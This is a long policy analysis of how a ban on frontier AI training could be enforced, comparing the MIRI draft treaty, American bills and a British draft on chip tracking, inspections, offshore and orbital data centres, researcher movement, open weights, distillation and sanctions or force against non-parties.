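Articles V to VII of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement set rules for tracking each large collection of AI chips from the factory to the end of its working life. Members would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Each country would submit a register of its chips, including their locations, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Members would have to announce any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

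Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and the search might become quite difficult below 100. Yet 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the agreement's training cap four times during the 120 days that members have to register their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could register the largest sites within the first ten days, but warn that registering in stages might give states more opportunity to hide chips.

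Article VI covers chip production, with monitoring from the time foundries make processors and memory until the finished chips are installed in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but sales to non-parties would face a presumption of denial. Chipmaking equipment would be more tightly restricted, even among members, because a country could join, build factories with it and then leave. The agreement's leading members could also cap annual chip production so that no member could build up a large stock before leaving.

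This offer is clearer than the one in S. 4214 because a country that joins and accepts monitoring can buy chips. It depends on Taiwan, which might be unable to sign because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the inspection agency.

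Under Article VII, inspectors would check what the declared chips do. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips, which would hinder large-scale training more than the use of finished models. If inspectors could not verify what a facility was doing, its chips would have to be switched off.

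This would treat rented access differently from the November rule. A company from a non-party could still rent chips in a member country, but inspectors would see if it tried to train a banned model, without needing to work out who ultimately owned the company. Scher and colleagues add that members could ban such rentals if necessary.

A country acting alone could adopt part of this system during the transition. It could register the chips on its territory, inspect how people use them, and require its own companies to report any chips they have abroad. The United States could also make foreign buyers accept inspections as a condition of sale. But it could not send inspectors into a Chinese data centre full of Chinese chips. Other governments might also refuse American inspectors where they would accept an international body.

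### Checking location and customers from a distance

Some checks might not require inspectors on site. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. In one method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia was now in Beijing, provided the owner could not tamper with the chip or extract the secret key that identifies it.

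Knowing a chip's location would not have exposed Alibaba's training in Southeast Asia, because the leased chips were where they were supposed to be. Detecting such training requires checks on customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allows case-by-case sales of certain AI chips to China, requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access and the exporter to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. ControlAI's British draft would let ministers require similar records from suppliers of compute in Britain. But a customer could hide its identity with a shell company, and a customer's name does not show what it is training.

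Chips that could report their own workload would be more useful for enforcing an AI ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a secure reporting mechanism would take two to five years to develop, although a less secure one could be ready within months. They think developers could then add the mechanism to existing chips in another year or two if governments already knew where the chips were. A country that passed a ban in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors and business records for the first few years.

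### Data centres at sea and in orbit

Developers could also try to avoid bans by putting chips where no country has territory, but some country nearly always has jurisdiction. A coastal state's law applies up to 12 nautical miles from its shore. It also has jurisdiction, up to 200 nautical miles out, over fixed installations that serve economic purposes, which would include a data centre on a platform. A ship on the high seas is normally under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registered it.

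Shipowners already choose flags for their low taxes and light rules, and Panama and Liberia have two of the largest registers. An AI developer could do the same with a ship that carries a data center. A 70-megawatt ship could run about 50,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 operations in roughly two months. It could load its training data in port and send the finished weights home by satellite. A country with a ban could bar the ship from its ports and prosecute its citizens on board, if its law covered them. But it would normally need the flag state's consent to stop the ship at sea.

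The sea-based data centres built so far do not test these rules. Microsoft ran servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020 and then abandoned the idea. Chinese companies have installed underwater data centres off Hainan and Shanghai, close enough to shore for Chinese law to apply. In 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines announced a plan to turn a ship into a floating data centre by 2027. These projects are attractive because cooling is cheap at sea and land and power are scarce ashore.

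Chips in orbit would fall under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which gives jurisdiction over a satellite to the state that registered it. The treaty also makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space, which they must authorise and supervise. Choosing a convenient register is harder than at sea, because only a launching state can register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, pays for or arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. A developer would need a government willing to take on that role and access to a rocket, and most launch capacity is in the United States and China.

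Orbital computing is still at an early stage. A Chinese group launched 12 computing satellites in May 2025, and that November the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100. That chip would take about 79 years to reach the MIRI cap of 10^24 operations. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts, more than a thousand times what the International Space Station's solar panels typically supply.

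Data centres at sea or in orbit would use the same chips as those on land, so their owners would depend on the same few suppliers. They would also need replacements, since AI chips become outdated within a few years and nobody can easily repair a satellite. But current American regulations do not count launching an item into space as an export, so a company could send controlled chips into orbit from Florida without an export licence, although it would still need approval for the launch. Section 4 of S. 4214 refers only to exports to or within countries, and the bill's moratorium covers "stationary items" on a site, a phrase that does not easily fit a satellite or a ship under way. A ban would have to name ships and spacecraft explicitly to cover them.

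## Researchers, methods and models that cross borders

Governments can control AI chips because only a few companies make them and each chip has to be physically shipped to its buyer. Neither is true of the knowledge behind frontier models. Researchers can move abroad, anyone can read a published method, and a finished model is a file that people can copy. A laboratory outside a ban still needs chips, but it needs fewer if it can hire people who have trained a frontier model or start from somebody else's weights.

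### Where researchers go

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and note a common belief that only a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. The paper on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier of its time, lists 199 authors. If 4% of those 5,000 people moved to one laboratory, they would form a team of about the same size.

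So far, most researchers have stayed where they were. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. But even a few departures can matter. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

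The 10% figure is a poor forecast for a ban. These researchers could do frontier work in the United States throughout the period, and a ban would remove that reason to stay. But they also had a home country with a strong AI industry to return to, which many of their colleagues lack.

A follower may not need many returnees. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could trace, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had worked or studied in the United States, and most of them are now in China. The sample cannot be used to estimate how many researchers leave the United States, because it consists of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. But it does show that a laboratory near the frontier can find most of its staff at home, so a ban that kept every American researcher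 in the country would not have stopped DeepSeek.

### Methods on paper and in memory

Researchers who never worked at an American company can learn a great deal from American research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and developers everywhere adopted it. Leading companies have since become more secretive, so their newer methods spread mainly when employees leave.

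The law can protect a company's files better than it can protect what its engineers remember. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. Prosecutors could trace the confidential files he had uploaded to a personal account. An engineer who remembers which experiments failed could save a new employer months of computing without leaving such evidence.

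### Released and leaked weights

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has released the weights. These models trail the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index of ability since January 2026. In hacking and other cyber skills, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to its *Open-weight models*. British government researchers had estimated four to seven months in August, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

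Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier depend on the test. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably more reliable. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

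If American developers stopped and open-weight developers kept up their pace, anyone could download a model as good as the best American model within four to ten months. The wait could be longer if open-weight developers depend on American progress. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so neither an American nor a British ban would stop their release.

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them. By mid-2025, training had already exceeded the limit in their proposed agreement, 10^24 operations, for 50 to 100 models, many of them open-weight. The agreement would therefore leave people free to use these models but ban further training of them above 10^23 operations. If the chips run in a fast, low-precision mode, as Scher and colleagues assume, the 16 H100s that anyone could keep without monitoring would reach the lower limit in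 about 73 days, so a patient group could do a fair amount of retraining in secret.

Weights can also spread against the developer's wishes. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone posted them online. Chip controls would not have helped, because Meta had already done the expensive training.

### Copying a model through its outputs

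A company can also imitate a closed model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, developers ask a strong model a great many questions and train their own model on the answers. Companies routinely use this technique to make smaller versions of their own models, but leading American companies prohibit customers from using it to build competing models.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of unauthorised distillation. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since late 2024. Moonshot allegedly used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy.

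That may be an exaggeration. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so even 15 billion copied tokens would be only a thousandth of the text a large model needs. Copied answers are far more useful per token than ordinary web pages, especially in the last stages of training, but the companies still had to train the underlying models. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1 came out. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

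If an American ban on training left existing American models on sale, foreign developers could go on copying them through distillation. They could not copy a model that nobody had trained, so distillation would do more to help them catch up with American developers than to overtake them. But a ban would give China the opportunity that Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, fears it is waiting for. According to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Harrigan thinks China is content to stay six to 12 months behind at 5% to 10% of the cost, until the American industry falters and China can invest heavily and leap ahead.

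### The 2026 bills on model extraction

Members of Congress proposed at least three bills against distillation in 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* would require a public list of foreign companies and individuals that extract capabilities from closed American models. The president could freeze their assets, and officials would vote on whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, a day before the White House issued a memorandum on the same problem, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* estimated that the bill would cost $35 million to carry out through 2031.

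The U.S. Senate's stricter *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* would require the government to list these companies and freeze their assets, unless the president certified that a waiver was in the national interest. Harrigan's own bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would only have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance.

The House and Senate bills would help enforce a ban in one respect, because they would apply to foreign developers in any country who extracted capabilities from an American model. A laboratory in Paris or Abu Dhabi could therefore face sanctions too. But both bills protect the commercial rights of the model's owner, and extraction is an offence only if the owner has not permitted it. An American company could still sell its outputs to a foreign laboratory as training data, or publish its weights, since the bills cover only closed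 models. The bills also target foreigners, so an American who moved abroad to do the copying would not qualify for the list, although the foreign employer would.

### The do-not-assist rule

Scher and colleagues try to restrict the knowledge directly. Article VIII of their agreement covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to train models outside monitored facilities, and advances in designing and making AI chips. An international technical body would divide this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "banned" work. Applied research, for example on medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

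Under the do-not-assist rule in paragraph 4, parties must not "assist, encourage, or share" banned research. The examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it, supplying controlled tools or chips, and arranging collaborations. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires somebody in a second country to operate chips in a third. If all three countries had joined, each would have to stop its part of the project, and none could argue that the real work was happening elsewhere.

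It is less clear how far the rule applies to people abroad. In a post on countries that stay outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says the rule binds members "and their persons" anywhere. But paragraph 4 mentions only parties, meaning states, and paragraph 3 requires each state to prevent banned research by anyone "within its jurisdiction". A government reluctant to prosecute could argue that a citizen living abroad is outside its jurisdiction. The Chemical Weapons Convention removes this doubt by requiring members to extend their criminal law to prohibited acts by their nationals anywhere. A similar sentence in Article VIII would fix most of the problem, although it would also have to cover companies, which the convention's clause does not.

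### Interviews, auditors and paid work

Research is harder to detect than a data centre, so Article IX relies on tracking people. Each member would set up an agency that knows the researchers in related fields and tells them what is forbidden. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, and the researcher's own government could attend. They could also monitor where these people work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. Tracking most of 5,000 people seems feasible, but it would be much harder to track the roughly 70,000 who attend top AI conferences. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could escape notice.

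Article X would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, void any non-disclosure agreement that forbids such a report, and require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If the agreement's governing council agreed by consensus, credible evidence could lead to an inspection, with access due within 24 hours. A country outside the agreement has no duty to admit inspectors. There, asylum may be the most useful provision, because it would give an employee with evidence somewhere safe to take it.

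Scher and colleagues at MIRI also propose paid positions in safer research for former AI developers, partly to make them more expensive for other countries to hire. They cite the precedent of the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Some evidence suggests that this approach helps. In a survey that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005, about a fifth of 602 Russian scientists said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so.

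Paying 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, little compared with what AI companies spend on chips. The most sought-after people would be harder to keep. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million, and a wealthy government could offer as much to the few dozen it wanted most.

### American rules that already follow people abroad

Since October 2022, the United States has required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even if they use no American products. ASML immediately told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and Americans at Chinese chip companies had to decide whether to resign.

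Similarly, a Treasury Department rule that took effect in January 2025 bars Americans from many kinds of investment in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Sanders and Casar pause uses the same threshold.

These rules show that a government can regulate its citizens' work and investments abroad without other governments' agreement. But the chip rule covers only China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, and the investment rule covers only China, Hong Kong and Macau. So after an American ban, an American could still join or finance a frontier laboratory in Canada, unless the ban itself said otherwise.

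### Where the rule would be hard to apply

In the United States, restrictions on "teaching" and "publishing" would be open to challenge under the constitutional right to free speech, which a treaty cannot override. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Nobody knows whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

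A narrower rule would have a better chance of surviving in court. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving training or expert advice to designated terrorist groups, partly because people remained free to speak independently. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably forbid Americans to train or advise a designated foreign laboratory. A ban on publishing a paper would be much more likely to be struck down.

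Academics would also face changing rules, because the technical body could reclassify research at any time. A doctoral student might start a project while it is legal and be unable to publish it three years later.

Citizenship is also an awkward basis for the rule. Only 31% of the leading researchers at American institutions in 2019 had earned their first degree in the United States, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, so many were probably foreigners. A foreigner who gives up American residence and goes home is no longer covered by a law on "US persons". Dual nationals can renounce their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese chip equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen when the 2022 rule took effect, and the company has since listed Yin as Chinese. Broad membership would help more than careful drafting, because a Chinese researcher who returned from California would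 still be subject to the agreement if China had joined it.

If researchers emigrated before the ban, a new criminal law normally cannot punish them for their earlier work, but it can require them to stop. Some would, as many Americans in the Chinese chip industry did. Others will have a family, a mortgage and perhaps a new passport abroad, so the threat of prosecution at home would deter them less.

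The rule could do even less about what is already public. Article VIII targets improvements, so a lecture on the transformer would probably remain legal. Research published later is a harder problem. If a laboratory outside the agreement posted a better training method online, researchers in member countries could read it within minutes. Members could punish those who applied it or passed it on, but the researchers who had read it would still know the method.

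### A researcher who resigns

Suppose the United States has banned frontier training, and an American researcher leaves a San Francisco company for a laboratory in a country without a ban. The researcher takes no files. The table compares an American ban alone with the MIRI agreement, assuming that the laboratory's country stays outside the agreement and that the United States applies the do-not-assist rule to its citizens everywhere.

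| What the researcher does | American ban alone | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Resigns | Legal, and nobody has to report it | Legal, but officials may be monitoring the researcher's employment and can offer paid safer work |
| Does banned work abroad | Possibly an offence, depending on whether the ban applies abroad | An offence |
| Asks a former colleague in San Francisco for advice | The colleague may be violating the ban | The colleague commits an offence by helping |
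| Goes on holiday to France | Extradition is unlikely, because France has no ban | France, if it is a member, could arrest and extradite the researcher |
| Decides to expose the laboratory | No special protection | Protection from retaliation, and asylum for the researcher and family |

Under the American bill, the researcher could face up to 20 years in prison. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Senator Sanders, compares this penalty to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The researcher could avoid it by staying out of the United States, as long as the host country refused extradition. A British researcher who left London for the same laboratory would not commit an offence under ControlAI's draft.

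The agreement would make the move less attractive and easier to detect, but the host country could still refuse to send the researcher back. By the time anyone made an arrest, the laboratory would have learned what the researcher knew. If that knowledge halved the compute needed for training, a laboratory with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a 290-day training run in 145 days. With 100 H100-equivalents, the same run would still take about 40 years, down from 80. The damage from one departure therefore depends heavily on how many chips the new employer already has.

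## State projects and rivals that the ban never covered

A national ban would not stop a foreign laboratory with its own chips and researchers from training larger models, even if no companies or researchers moved abroad to escape it. Some people who support a halt also think it would fail for this reason if one country acted alone.

### The catch-up argument

The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that if the leading country stopped alone, the second-place country would catch up and continue. A partial halt would also change who reaches the frontier first, because the most cautious countries would stop while the reckless ones raced ahead.

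ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, makes the same prediction but uses it to argue against any ban. Its president, Daniel Castro, responded to the American bill by warning that China would keep developing advanced AI whatever the United States did. Castro thinks a decisive Chinese lead would harm the American economy and national security while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks. He also thinks Americans would give up medical and scientific advances because of largely speculative dangers.

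A national ban can't permanently prevent superintelligence if a capable rival keeps going, but it could delay it by much longer than the rival's lag. Suppose American companies would need two more years to build superintelligence, and a Chinese company needs six months to reach today's American frontier, as Scher and colleagues estimate. If that company then advanced as fast as the Americans would have, it would finish in two and a half years, and the ban would have delayed superintelligence by six months. If it advanced at half that speed, it would need four years after catching up, and the delay would be two and a half years. The delay is shorter if the ban comes late. If the Americans were only six months from superintelligence when the ban began, even the half-speed rival would finish just a year later than they would have.

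The objection is stronger because the American ban would be permanent. A country that had paused for a year could resume if a rival caught up, whereas Congress would first have to repeal a permanent ban, and by then the companies might have lost many of their researchers. But anyone who believes that nobody can control superintelligence would see little point in resuming, since a second project would not make the first one safer.

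Some critics share the sponsors' fears but prefer to start with diplomacy. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban. Steinhauser had already urged Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Such a deal would bind the main rival from the start, but either government could delay it indefinitely.

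### China in late 2026

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by four to ten months, depending on the test, but the gap in computing power is much wider. By Epoch AI's November estimate, Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. At the same utilisation, a training run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger.

China has plenty of electricity, so its main shortage is chips. Jeffrey Kessler, then the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That estimate is now old, but Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

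This shortage would not keep a Chinese company from reaching today's frontier. If China has a tenth of the world's AI compute, it has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and a tenth of those could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 17 days. The shortage would matter more afterwards, when the company would have to run for itself the failed experiments that American companies now run first. The half-speed case is therefore plausible, although an American ban could ease the shortage if the US government let Nvidia sell China the chips that American developers no longer wanted.

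At least one large Chinese company, Alibaba, openly wants to build superintelligence, which its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described as the ultimate goal in September 2025. The government's public position is vaguer. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, partly to give poorer countries better access to the technology, and Beijing has since called for AI to stay under human control. Neither statement includes an offer to stop training larger models. Some Chinese scientists would go further, including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, who signed an international statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

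### Countries that import their chips

About 3.1 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States and China, and some governments are quickly acquiring more. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each chip does the work of roughly 2.5 H100s, so either company's allocation could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. That same autumn, Nvidia announced plans to supply South Korea's government and leading companies with more than 260,000 chips.

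These countries also have their own AI programmes. A government institute in Abu Dhabi develops the Falcon models, and South Korea pays domestic companies to build national models. Neither country is as close to the frontier as China, and both depend on American suppliers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers it vital that countries with many advanced chips join an agreement, and expects most to join because they rely on trade with the United States, China or both. That pressure would be much weaker if only one of the two had a ban, because the other would compete for their business.

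### Would a rival want to continue?

One reply to Castro is that a follower may slow down without a leader to learn from, though nobody has measured by how much. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers another. It argues that a government that understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, because its own people would die too.

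In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a reckless government might take the gamble if it expected a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They believe the real odds are far worse, and that leaders who recognised this would help enforce a treaty out of fear for their own lives.

The outcome depends mainly on whether governments come to believe this. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They also report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. That is closer to the reckless government's gamble than to certain death, so better information about expert opinion might not be enough to make every government stop.

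The supplement also points out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because nobody would win a nuclear war. But North Korea did build them despite a treaty and heavy sanctions, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear the building of superintelligence itself.

An American ban could still win over a worried government that was racing only because it expected the United States to build superintelligence anyway. MIRI's *Summary*, an overview of four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, suggests that the United States could also use a domestic pause as leverage for a global one. This would require confidence that other countries' AI was not yet dangerous, and MIRI thinks an international pause would probably be safer and easier to achieve politically. A temporary pause gives a president more to bargain with than a permanent ban, because the president can offer to extend it if China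 stops and threaten to end it if China does not. The pause in the American bill would not work this way, because it would end when the new department was ready, whatever China had done by then.

### Government projects in the country with the ban

A rival government would also want to know whether the country with the ban had stopped its own military and intelligence agencies. Under clauses 11 and 16 of ControlAI's British draft, the prohibitions bind the Crown, which includes government departments and the armed forces. The draft has no exemption for national security. An intelligence agency that trained an AI system to break into computer networks autonomously could be committing an offence, because hacking is one of the draft's precursor skills.

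The enforcement part of the draft, which contains the penalties, inspections and emergency directions, has no clause that binds the Crown. British laws normally bind the Crown only expressly or by clear implication, so a department could argue that inspectors had no right to enter its buildings, although its officials and contractors might still be personally liable. The inspectors would also act for the Home Secretary, who would have to investigate fellow ministers. Parliament could bind the Crown by adding one clause. To remove the conflict of interest, it would need to give inspections of government sites to an independent body.

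Even then, a British agency could help fund a project carried out entirely in the United States, because the draft covers only activities in the United Kingdom.

It is less clear whether the American bill covers government projects. The summary by Sanders and Casar says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, and mentions neither federal agencies nor the military. American courts presume that "person" in a federal law does not include the government. In 2019, for example, the Supreme Court held that the Postal Service was not a "person" who could use a procedure for challenging patents. "Entity" is broader and might include an agency, but if the bill is meant to cover the military, it should say so.

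The bill's charter system also seems designed for companies. According to Roll Call, firms would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. A secret military system would never be deployed publicly, so it would not need that approval even if the rules applied to the Pentagon.

If federal agencies were exempt, the government could run what MIRI calls a US National Project, possibly a centralised programme like the Manhattan Project, to reach superintelligence before any other country. The government already has access to suitable chips. In October 2025, the Department of Energy announced a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks. The ban would also make recruitment easier, because the project would be the only place in the United States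 where researchers could legally do frontier work. The project would still need contractors, who would count as "persons" under the ban unless the exemption covered them too.

MIRI considers such a project too dangerous because its developers would race ahead without knowing how to control the result, and because other powers might sabotage it or go to war to stop it. An exemption would also undermine the diplomacy that the bill requires, because China would have little reason to give up its own programmes if the United States had merely moved the work from companies to a government laboratory.

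An explicit ban on government work would not guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections that might have exposed the programme. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but warn that governments may build them as they come to see superintelligence as strategically valuable.

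### What MIRI would offer and withhold

The MIRI agreement contains incentives to join and penalties for staying out. The United States could use several of them during the transition, but most would work much better with partners.

| Measure | Could the United States use it alone? | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to computing for safe uses | Yes | China's chips and its influence over other countries |
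| Technical help and shared monitoring costs | Partly | Other members to share the costs |
| Import bans on AI services | Yes | Other large markets with the same ban |
| Economic sanctions and visa bans | Yes | Allies, and China's support |
| Sabotage or military strikes | Yes | A promise by other powers not to retaliate |
| Duties on states that withdraw | No | A treaty to withdraw from |

The main reward for joining would be access to the members' computing clusters for socially beneficial uses of AI. Wealthier members would also give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects smaller countries to hesitate because monitoring is expensive for them, particularly in the early years, when few members share the work and there are many non-parties to watch.

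If the United States had a ban, it could make a similar offer to any country that passed its own. American data centres would still have chips for running existing models, and cheap access might persuade a country that had little hope of building a frontier model anyway. The offer would be much less attractive to China, which already runs capable models and wants to avoid depending on American computers.

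Import bans would stop companies and consumers in member countries from buying AI services developed outside the agreement. The MIRI team fears that foreign developers with lower safety costs would otherwise undercut companies in countries that join, so those companies would lobby their governments to stay out. Successful developers in countries outside the agreement would also lobby against joining, because they could make huge profits by pushing closer to superintelligence. A national ban would strengthen these developers if it sent them the banned companies' customers.

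Import bans could thus both reduce leakage and encourage countries to join. If the United States adopted one alone, foreign developers would lose American customers but could still sell to everyone else. Americans could also download open-weight models or reach foreign services through a VPN. Britain's market is so small that a British import ban would hardly affect a foreign developer's plans. ControlAI's draft requires ministers to seek a treaty that lets its members take measures to bring in non-parties, but does not specify the measures.

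Countries can impose financial sanctions without a treaty, but a large target may retaliate. China responded to American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The agreement also suggests asking the UN Security Council to act, but China and the United States could each veto any resolution against their own programmes. The Council sanctioned North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, but only because China and the other permanent members allowed it.

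Withholding new chips would weaken a non-party more gradually. The MIRI team expects the non-party's stock of useful chips to shrink as existing ones wear out and become obsolete. That would take years, but a Chinese company might need only months to catch up.

### Sabotage and force

Article XII of the agreement goes much further. If a member has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence or is about to start, it may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies they should follow other measures such as sanctions. The state taking them must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It may not use them to seize territory or change a government.

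Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. This promise could do a lot to prevent escalation, but it would not bind a non-party. Scher and colleagues base the attacks on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before one happens, and most would find it harder still to justify self-defence against a training run.

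The precedents are not very reassuring. The United States and Israel reportedly used Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran kept enriching uranium, and in June 2025 both countries bombed its nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues also cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. Unlike Iran and Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, and no country has bombed another nuclear power's data centres to stop a research project.

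*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that enforcing a treaty may require military force, or even war if the other side escalates. It argues that the major powers should make their intentions extremely clear in advance to prevent miscalculation. A joint warning from the United States, China and Russia might well deter a smaller state. A country with only a national ban would have to make the threat alone, over work its own companies had been doing legally until recently.

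A threat may also fail because nobody notices the project in time. MIRI warns that governments relying on sabotage would have to find each project and stop it before it became dangerous, and that tensions between them could lead to war. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, an agreement could also break up if members with their own chips doubted that anyone could stop the outsider and joined the race themselves.

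The British draft would require ministers to plan how the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police would coordinate if work abroad seemed likely to produce superintelligence. Ministers would have to test these plans at least every six months. The plans could help Britain respond, but the draft does not authorise an attack or give Britain any other new way to stop the foreign project.

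### Disputes and withdrawal

Even if China joined an agreement, it could later break the rules or leave. Under Article XI, a member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In five days, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, or 17 times the agreement's training cap, so a cheating member could complete a banned run before its explanation was due. A run of 10^26 operations would take about a month on the same chips, which leaves more time to intervene.

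The agreement's Executive Council could then order extra monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. But the Council would initially consist only of the United States and China, so it could hardly rule against either without that country's vote.

Article XV would let a member withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under supervision. After leaving, it would still be subject to protective actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

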